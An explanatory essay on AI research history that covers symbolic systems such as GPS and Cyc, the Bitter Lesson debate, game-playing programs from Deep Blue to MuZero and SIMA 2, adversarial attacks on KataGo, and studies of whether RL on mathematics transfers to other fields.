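Anderson believes that means-ends analysis is innate in humans and other primates. If he is right, GPS's designers had found a real component of general reasoning. He also thinks research in this tradition suffered because it couldn't explain how people change with practice. Newell's later program Soar, a *cognitive architecture* (a fixed set of mechanisms meant to support all kinds of thinking), partly addressed this problem. Newell thought routine activity and difficult problem-solving have the same underlying structure and differ in how much search they need. Soar searches when its existing rules don't determine what to do, and it can store the result as a new rule to avoid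 repeating the search. Researchers were still developing Soar in the 2020s, but it has remained mainly a research tool.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

In the 1980s, programs containing specialised knowledge from human experts easily surpassed general methods such as GPS's, according to AI100's *Does it appear "building in how we think" works* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of AI. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought a general reasoner would need a great deal of general knowledge. He had already written programs that used rules of thumb to look for new ideas. They made promising discoveries at first but, according to Yuxi Liu, soon stalled because they had exhausted the rules they started with.

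Lenat launched Cyc in 1984. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research, Lenat planned to have people enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to learn on its own by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

These foundations consisted of things so obvious that nobody writes them down. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and "You cannot remember events that have not happened yet." Cyc stores such knowledge as logical statements. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, it records that Bob is an engineer by linking the entry for Bob to the entry for engineer through the relation "works-as". A program called an inference engine then combines the statements. If Cyc contains the rules "anyone who is eating is awake" and "anyone who is awake is not asleep", and someone adds that Bob is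 eating, the engine can conclude that Bob isn't asleep.

Good rules cover many cases at once. Lenat points out that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A programmer can state that dividing a substance gives smaller amounts of the same substance, and then list peanut butter, water and sand as substances, instead of writing a separate rule for each. Exceptions are harder to handle. Lenat also notes that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and "usually" is awkward for a system based on proof. A surgeon might see a heart, so the system needs some way to withdraw a conclusion when the circumstances change.

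Cyc grew far beyond its original plan. In 1986, Lenat estimated that it would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, which reproduces a 2023 obituary, reports more than 25 million rules and more than 2,000 person-years. Liu gives 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million, or about $7 per assertion. The totals differ, perhaps because people count rules and assertions differently, but both are about a hundred times Lenat's first estimate. A shortage of rules is therefore hard to blame for the outcome, unless that estimate was more than a hundred times too low.

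Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its makers considered it ready for use after 31 years. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among the organizations that sought its help with tasks such as preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. This shows there was demand for Cyc, but it doesn't show how well Cyc did the work.

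Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and partly blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp. Even the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), never managed to use it. The lack of evidence counts somewhat less against Cyc because outsiders couldn't run their own tests. But if Cycorp had built a general reasoner, it would have had strong commercial reasons to demonstrate it at some point in four decades.

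The success of language models challenges Lenat's premise more directly. He expected a machine to need a hand-built stock of common sense before it could learn by reading, but language models learned from text without one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which reviews an old dispute over whether Cyc was promising, concludes that today's most advanced systems don't need Cyc's knowledge. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sympathetic. He doesn't expect anyone to plug Cyc into a modern system, but he thinks machines still need to represent common sense and reason about it. Late in life, Lenat proposed adding an engine like Cyc to language models to make them more trustworthy. This role is more modest, and it is plausible because a person can inspect each step of a logical proof.

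### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that 70 years of AI research favour general methods that use growing computing power. In AI100's summary of his examples, championship chess and Go programs use no strategies specific to those games, statistics has steadily replaced linguistics in speech recognition, and learning from data has replaced hand-designed methods in computer vision. In each case, systems that relied more on computation overtook those built on researchers' own understanding of the subject.

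Rodney Brooks replied that AI's successes "have all required substantial amounts of human ingenuity". AI100 notes that this was something of a turnaround for Brooks, who was known for building intelligent behaviour out of simple interactions with the world.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) is hard to classify as either a general method or a system built on human knowledge. AI100 counts it among the general-purpose methods, but it couldn't use more computing power to improve how it guided its search, as a learning system can. Cyc is a better example of the reliance on built-in knowledge that Sutton warned against.

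Convolution, a technique used in image-recognition networks, is a good test of both views. A convolutional network detects a pattern, such as an edge, by moving a small filter across the whole image. With a filter of 3 by 3 pixels and an image of 200 by 200, a network that learned a separate filter for each of the 40,000 positions would need 360,000 weights to detect one pattern everywhere. A convolutional network needs nine, because it uses the same filter at every position.

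Convolutional networks are designed on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They learn from data what an edge or a cat looks like. Sutton is right that learning replaced most of the hand-designed features, but people still had to think of applying the same filter across the whole image, as Brooks points out.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) tested a transformer on images cut into patches. The transformer has much less built-in knowledge of how images are arranged than a convolutional network does. When trained on about 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but when trained on about 300 million, it did better. The built-in knowledge was a substitute for data, and it helped less when data were plentiful.

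That supports Sutton in fields with enormous amounts of data and Brooks in fields without them. AI100's example of a field with little data is predicting whether a heart-lung transplant will succeed, since surgeons have performed only a few hundred worldwide. But convolution is a fairly mild structure, and it concerns perception. The experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, in which vision networks also learned from tables of data, suggests that convolution doesn't even limit a network to images. Convolution's success is therefore weak evidence that designers should build in something as specific as a reasoning module.

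### The modern case for building structure in

Few advocates of built-in structure now want to write down everything a machine should know. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that systems should learn, but with some of the advantages children have, including an early grasp of how objects move and what other people want, and an ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts. They cited, for example, a network that learned Atari games from about 924 hours of play per game, while the human player it was compared with had practised for about two hours per game.

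The comparison favors the human, who came to the game with years of experience of seeing, moving and using tools. The network had nothing equivalent, but that difference is also Lake and colleagues' point. They left open how much of people's background knowledge is innate and how much they learn early in life.

In a reply published alongside the paper, Matthew Botvinick and other researchers at DeepMind agreed with most of the list of ingredients, including the importance of internal models of the world, but they wanted agents to build their own models with as little human engineering as possible. The main question is whether what a designer builds in helps a system learn or limits it to the designer's idea of the problem. The convolution experiment suggests that it can do both, depending on the amount of data.

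François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, proposes a different combination in *Deep Learning with Python*. He distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by approximate similarity, as when someone recognises a beetle because it looks like other beetles. The other finds an exact structure that different things share, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job. Chollet thinks neural networks are very good at the first and almost unable to do the second.

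His example is sorting numbers. A network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort a list of five, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to train again for lists of ten. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length. To recognise handwritten digits, though, a programmer might write thousands of lines of rules and get 90% right, while a network does better with less effort.

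Chollet therefore wants systems to write small programs for each new problem. In *program synthesis*, a computer searches for a program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. This needs few examples, but the search grows exponentially, as it did in GPS. With 20 possible instructions, there are 3.2 million five-instruction programs. Chollet would have a neural network suggest which instructions look promising. If it narrowed the choice to three at each step, only 243 programs would be left, though the search would fail whenever the network left out a necessary instruction. The system would also save useful code in a library and reuse it on other problems.

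Some systems already combine learning with hand-written structure. Chollet cites DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars. The cars use neural networks to update a 3D model of their surroundings, and engineers built many assumptions into that model. AI100 describes Dr. Fill, a program that combined neural networks, older AI techniques and knowledge of crosswords, and beat all the human entrants at a 2021 crossword tournament. Each of these systems does only one kind of task, so they show that hybrids can work well, but not that hybrids can reason generally.

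The hybrid view has had a mixed record since then. AI100 suggested in 2021 that deep learning's dominance might be ending and that combinations of neural networks and symbolic reasoning might make the most progress over the next decade. Five years later, the leading general systems are still large neural networks, most of them transformers. Chollet himself describes program synthesis as a niche field that can so far produce only very short programs.

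Chollet was right, though, that making models larger would not be enough to solve his ARC-AGI puzzles. Models improved sharply on them in 2024 once they could search or keep learning while working on a problem, and later models have nearly solved the original version. All the top entries in the 2024 ARC Prize competition worked this way. So did OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length in words before it answers. Chollet counts this as a kind of search, and on that definition o3 is a step towards his proposal. But OpenAI developed this ability by training a language model with reinforcement learning, without having to design a separate language of symbols for it to reason in, which is closer to what Botvinick and his colleagues wanted.

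Many systems in 2026 are also hybrids in a looser sense, because a language model can write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. The program provides the exactness Chollet wants for tasks such as sorting. The programming language is built-in structure, but people designed it decades ago for their own use, and the model learned to use it from examples.

### What the failures can show

GPS and Cyc differed from modern systems in more than how much their designers built in. GPS ran on computers with very little power, and nobody could have trained a large language model in the 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network from the same period, learned from examples and also failed to produce general intelligence. Someone comparing GPS with the perceptron in 1965 would have had little reason to prefer learning to built-in reasoning.

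Projects that expected generality to emerge and got nothing are easy to forget. Decades of disappointing neural networks now look like early steps towards a success, whereas people remember GPS and Cyc as dead ends. Before Cyc, Lenat wrote programs that he hoped would keep discovering new ideas from a small set of starting rules, and he turned to hand-written knowledge because they stalled. A fair count would include every such failure, but nobody seems to have made one.

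Scarce computing power is a weaker excuse for Cyc, which Lenat's team was still developing when neural networks began to improve rapidly. Liu puts Cyc's cost at $200 million, much more than the millions of dollars that AI100 says GPT-3 cost to build. But the comparison leaves out the earlier research behind GPT-3 and the value of its training text, which millions of people had written for other reasons. Cyc's staff had to write their material themselves, and when they started there was no web to collect it from.

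The record is fairly strong evidence against specifying general reasoning by hand and adding learning later. It is much weaker evidence against building some helpful structure into a learning system, since neither GPS nor Cyc took that approach, and convolutional networks used it successfully for years.

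## What game-playing systems show

Game-playing programs help show how much built-in structure a learning system needs, because developers spent two decades replacing that structure with learning. IBM's Deep Blue depended on thousands of hand-chosen features of chess positions. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, played chess at a superhuman level without using the rules to look ahead. The method became much more general, but each trained agent still played only one game.

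### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 special-purpose chess chips that examined about 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that match. It evaluated positions by combining more than 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure.

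People chose those features. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation. They added features to correct weaknesses seen in the lost games and in practice games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also drew on a database of grandmaster games.

This is the kind of specialised knowledge that helped expert systems overtake GPS, and it had the same drawback, which is that a program lacks any knowledge its designers leave out. The chips in Deep Thought 2, an earlier machine from the same project, couldn't recognise when the players' remaining bishops were on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team had to add a software patch, which slowed the machine down and caused faults in its search. The features would also have been useless in any game but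 chess.

This approach did not work for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn to play it.

DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through reinforcement learning. It trained a second network to predict the winner from a given position. A tree search used the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. DeepMind had replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with learning, but it still supplied human games,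 a few hand-designed features, the rules and the search.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that it started with random weights and played against itself. This self-play loop is easiest to follow in a single position. Suppose that only three moves are worth considering (the numbers in this example are invented).

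1. The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move, say 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. It also estimates the result on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Here the estimate is 0.2.
2. The search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average value it has found for that move so far, and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the network favours and shrinks each time the search returns to them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path.
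3. Suppose the search finds a strong reply to A. It then spends more simulations on B, ending with 400 for A, 1,000 for B and 200 for C. These shares, 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%, are the improved probabilities, and the program uses them to choose its move.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's shares and its estimate moves towards the actual result. The new network guides the next round of searches.

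The quantity that training reduces is:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In this formula, v is the estimated result and z is the actual one. The network gives move a the probability p(a), the search gives it π(a), and Σ sums over all the moves. The last term discourages large weights, θ, and c sets how strongly. If the player in the example goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second is about 1.13, and it would fall to 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

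The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network stronger play to imitate. The search also improves as the network improves.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master used much the same algorithm but also used human games and features.

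A more controlled comparison also suggests that human examples helped at first in Go but later limited performance. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to imitate human experts. It remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first day of training.

The researchers also found some direct support for the shared-core argument. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks to choose moves and evaluate positions. When the researchers combined them into one network, its predictions of expert moves became slightly less accurate, but the program gained about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The researchers attributed part of the gain to faster computation, but more of it to the common representation that the network learned from training on both tasks. However,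 both tasks involve the same Go positions, so they are much more closely related than algebra and planning.

AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions well through training, but its designers wrote the search procedure, the part of the program that most resembles deliberate reasoning. Adding search to the fully trained network raised its Elo rating from 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, to 5,185. AlphaGo Zero is therefore not a clean example of reasoning that emerges from training.

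### One method for many games

Go suits a convolutional network because a pattern of stones usually means the same thing wherever it appears on the board. Chess suits one less well because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in a single move. Chess was therefore a fair test of whether DeepMind's method was general or specific to Go.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a slightly simpler version of AlphaGo Zero applied to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The researchers removed a trick that exploited the symmetry of the Go board and used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration. Each program then played 100 games against a leading opponent.

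| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years to produce the chess games, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years.

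AlphaZero also searched far more selectively than its opponents. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong.

AlphaZero's generality lies in its training method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights each time, so the results don't show whether a network that had mastered Go would have learned chess faster. Later experiments on language models trained on games address this kind of question.

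AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game. Its search used them to work out the board position after each move, which moves were legal and when the game was over. This is a serious limitation outside games, because nobody can give a program the exact rules of a factory or a market.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program whose search uses a model learned from experience instead of the game's rules. The model has three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into an internal summary. The second uses that summary and a possible action to predict the next summary and any immediate reward. The third uses a summary to suggest moves and estimate the final result. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies the second part five times without running the game itself.

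MuZero's training requires only that its summary of the game lead to correct predictions of rewards, good moves and results. The summary doesn't have to depict the board, and it can leave out a video game's decorative background. This training objective is close to the one Goldfeder and colleagues propose. MuZero also shows why it is hard to label a world model as built-in or emergent. Its designers decided that it would have one, and training determined what the model contained.

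MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, reaching a median score of 2,041% on a scale where 100% is the performance of human testers. It used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less data reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game. That is about 926 hours of play, almost exactly as much as the Atari network in Lake and colleagues' comparison had.

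MuZero's learned model was more useful in Go than in Atari games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times the search time it had in training, and it did as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

### What the designers still supplied

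DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. That is true of Go strategy, but people still supplied many other things.

| Program | What the designers supplied | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Evaluation features, rules, search, grandmaster games | Very little |
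| AlphaGo | Human games, some features, rules, tree search | Which moves to explore, who is likely to win |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, symmetries of the board, tree search, convolution | The same, without human games |
| AlphaZero | Rules, layout of the board, tree search, convolution | The same, in three games |
| MuZero | Format of the input, legal moves in the current position, tree search, convolution | The same, plus how the game responds to each move |

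In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) argued that DeepMind's results show the power of building in the right things. In his view, a system's abilities depend on four ingredients: innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have only experience and some minimal rule for learning from it. The AlphaGo programs started with tree search, convolution, the layout of the board and the rules of the game. DeepMind also adjusted what it built in for each game, using the board's symmetry in Go but not in chess, where doing so would have hurt performance.

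Marcus contrasted them with DeepMind's Atari program of 2015, which had no rules, no tree search and no representation of any particular game beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this program on Go and failed. If so, the additional structure must explain part of AlphaGo's success. He was guessing about an unpublished experiment, but the Elo ratings with and without search support his conclusion.

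Marcus also pointed out that the finished programs could do little with their knowledge. A person who knows Go can play on a board of a different size, try to lose, or say whether the position is symmetrical. AlphaGo would probably have had to train again from scratch for a new board or a new goal, and it couldn't answer questions. In these respects its built-in structure, which included the size of the board, was more specific than anything people are plausibly born with.

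MuZero tested part of this argument nearly two years later. Marcus had expected that a system would need broader innate machinery to play both board games and Atari games than to play either alone. MuZero played both using one algorithm, with fewer of the rules built in than AlphaZero, so he overestimated how much game knowledge designers must supply. But DeepMind kept the tree search and convolution that he considered most important, and it added a component for learning a model of the game, which is arguably new machinery.

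His more lasting point is that when researchers strip a system down to the least structure that works for one category of task, they learn what that category needs. AlphaZero's category was two-player games with no hidden information, no chance and a clear winner. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that even MuZero doesn't directly address games like poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. DeepMind also chose to test these methods on problems where a program can practise millions of times at no risk and always receives the result. Silver and Hassabis were careful to say they hoped similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding.

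The tree search and convolution built into these programs are useful in many subjects and far less specific than the detailed knowledge in Deep Blue or Cyc. The programs are evidence for building in a few broad procedures and leaving the rest to learning, which is less structure than Marcus wanted but more than "tabula rasa" suggests.

### The 2017 exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence in an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the possibility of a single AI system rapidly becoming more capable than the rest of the world. Hanson had argued that a system's architecture matters less than the knowledge it accumulates and the specialised parts that many companies would develop and sell to each other. If he was right, a single project would be unlikely to get far ahead in many fields at once.

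Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, replied that AlphaGo Zero needed neither accumulated human tactics nor parts from a large market. He summarised his earlier position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." DeepMind improved its program by discarding all the Go tactics people had developed over centuries, and that one laboratory built a simpler system than the one before. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

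He acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI. But he argued that if progress towards general AI depends on slowly assembling specialised knowledge, then progress in narrow fields should too, and progress in Go had not.

Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. A sorting algorithm puts a million names in order faster than any clerk, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many fields. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition, but saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need, or close to the last. In his experience, most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. A payroll program, for instance, uses ordinary arithmetic and sorting, but most of the work goes into handling tax rules, exceptions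 and changes in the law.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what happens when someone combines the tools. Hanson thought broad competence would need a great deal of complicated detail, while Yudkowsky thought a few simple ideas could replace most of it once somebody found the right ones.

Hanson said the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both broad and capable. The human brain is one, and he expected artificial ones to provide more evidence once they existed. Until then, he suggested looking at the complexity of the broadest existing systems. He thought a single capable system that mainly uses one simple tool would be weak evidence. In the later discussion, one reader said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if scientists found that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems kept becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

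Yudkowsky noted that Hanson's side could argue that Go is a closed system with known rules, whereas the real world may be full of facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that thinks quickly. He suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it. By the same reasoning, if each new field kept requiring its own specialised parts, that would count in Hanson's favour.

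AlphaZero soon provided a small test. A reader had commented under Yudkowsky's post that a program like AlphaGo would do less well at chess, because counting the pieces already reveals a lot about who is winning, and fast search matters more than subtle judgement. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish less than two months later, the reader called the result impressive but noted that AlphaZero's chips had roughly 5,000 times the raw processing power. He estimated that Stockfish with that much more power would have scored about 80% against its ordinary self, compared with AlphaZero's 64%. The estimate is very rough, and Stockfish couldn't easily have used the same chips, but the comparison is a reasonable caution against giving the architecture all the credit.

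Language models are much closer to the evidence Hanson asked for, because they can do many kinds of tasks. About three years after Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented that he thought much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised algorithms without extra training for their tasks, and it improved substantially when OpenAI made it larger. But GPT-3 still lost to the best specialised systems on many tasks, and a year later Kokotajlo estimated that it had been only a year or two ahead of its competitors, which is a small lead for a scenario in which one project gets far ahead of everyone else.

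Language models also owe their breadth to the kind of accumulated human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero discarded. Another reader anticipated this in 2017, pointing out that people learn most of what they know about China from other people, and that a general AI would too. A program can discover everything about Go by playing it, because the rules contain all the information, but it could not learn the population of Shanghai through self-play.

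Both men were therefore partly right. A fairly simple architecture was enough for a broad system, which favours Yudkowsky's view, but the system had to absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge, which favours Hanson's. Neither clearly predicted that one simple learner would take in so much of that knowledge at once, without people sorting it into specialised parts.

### One agent for many games

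The obvious next step after AlphaZero was to train a single agent on many tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, images and joystick movements into one kind of sequence, and the network learned to predict what came next. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato reached at least half of an expert's score.

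Gato was general in that it did many tasks with one set of weights, but it learned them mostly by imitating specialists, many of which were agents trained on a single task each. This shows that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but not that the skills help each other. When the researchers gave Gato demonstrations of four tasks it hadn't trained on, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing.

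DeepMind's XLand project aimed more directly at unfamiliar tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a program that generates 3D worlds and games, with goals such as standing near a yellow sphere while keeping an opponent away from it. Another part of the system selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage. Each of the final agents practised about 3.4 million tasks, drawn from 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

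After training in XLand, the agents scored at least some reward on nearly all of the new tasks that a person could do. They also showed some ability at hide and seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of training. When they didn't know what to do, they often tried things until something worked. This is transfer, and it came from an objective that rewarded only success at individual games. But the new tasks used the same kinds of objects, movements and goals as the old ones, and the designers had chosen the variety of tasks to produce general ability, so they built generality in through the curriculum.

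A successor called AdaptiveAgent (AdA) learned new tasks much faster. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team gave the agent several attempts at each task and a memory that lasted across attempts. Some tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touched. An agent that used its first attempt to find the rule could do well on later ones, so training rewarded exploration without anyone programming the agent to explore.

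AdA adapted to new tasks in these worlds within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied tasks all improved its performance. These results fit the idea that varied tasks push a network towards general skills, and AdA comes closer than AlphaZero to a system that is general because it can learn. The main uncertainty is how far this ability extends, since AdA only worked in worlds of coloured shapes.

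SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays commercial 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can follow instructions in games it hasn't trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and can apply an idea such as mining in one game to harvesting in another. DeepMind reported that it still struggles with long, multi-step tasks. SIMA 2 is the most flexible agent in this series, but it runs on Gemini, a language model that had already learned from text and images what mining and harvesting are. Its success with new games is therefore evidence about broad pretraining at least as much as about training on games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, measures this kind of ability more directly.

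### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that a program that beats every human at Go doesn't necessarily understand the game's basic concepts. They studied KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly through self-play, as AlphaZero did. They kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

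The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Ordinary amateurs could still beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by letting it surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, and then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

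A human player can see the problem easily. Connected stones survive only while they have an empty point next to them, or can get one, whether they form a ring or a line. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trap and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played.

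KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging groups of stones that works in nearly all self-play positions but fails for large rings. These rings rarely arise in self-play, so training rarely exposes the mistake, as in György and colleagues' example of comparing two numbers. AlphaGo Zero's training gave an earlier hint of this. It learned ladders, capturing sequences that can stretch across the whole board, only after it had learned much subtler ideas, whereas human beginners learn ladders early.

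KataGo's developers tried to correct the weakness by adding examples of the trap to its training, and the program became much better at avoiding the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One was to alternate between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them. The other was to replace the convolutional network with a transformer, in case the trap exploited convolution's focus on small areas of the board. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap.

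The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the main cause, and the failure of the added examples suggests that KataGo learned to recognise particular traps without learning the general rule. A few lines of ordinary code could check whether a group of stones of any shape has an empty point next to it. These results are some of the best evidence that a narrow objective and narrow data can produce extraordinary skill without the general concepts people would assume lie behind it.

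This is also a harsh test, because no human champion has to face an opponent who has practised millions of times against a frozen copy of their brain. People might have similar blind spots that nobody has had the means to find. Humans and KataGo differ more clearly in how they respond to losing. A professional who lost to the ring trap would work out why and probably wouldn't fall for a variation of it the next day, whereas KataGo needed a large amount of new training and still lost to the next version of the trap.

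## Experiments on whether narrow training transfers

Language models can be used to test whether practice in one field helps in another because, unlike Go programs, which can only play Go, they can attempt tasks in many fields. Researchers take a pretrained model, train it further in a single domain such as mathematics, and compare its scores before and after on tasks it didn't practise, such as programming, science questions and planning. Only the extra training differs between the two versions, so any change in those scores comes from that training or from chance.

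The main limit of this design is that the starting model already has broad abilities, so narrow training may only bring out what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers could avoid this by training a model to reason before training it on ordinary text, but pretraining is expensive and most start with a pretrained model.

### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning-tuned models. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. RL improved the copies' abilities in other fields, while supervised fine-tuning often made them lose some of the abilities they already had. One likely reason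 is that fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source, whereas RL trains it on its own answers and so changes it less.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effects of RL also depend heavily on the starting model. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. At each of 200 steps, each model attempted 512 problems 16 times, making about 1.6 million attempts in total. Training strengthened whatever had led to correct final answers. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

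| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling other software | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
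| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, rose together on two, and fell together on four. Some of the changes are too small to mean much, but those in planning and tool use are not. Training on mathematics improved Qwen's planning and worsened Gemma's, so a study of only one model would have reached a conclusion about planning that depended on which model it used.

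Qwen came straight from pretraining, while Gemma had already been trained further to follow instructions. This may explain why Qwen improved on CoQA, where the answer is in a passage given to the model. Qwen could probably already find the answers, and RL on mathematics problems more likely taught it to give one and stop than to read.

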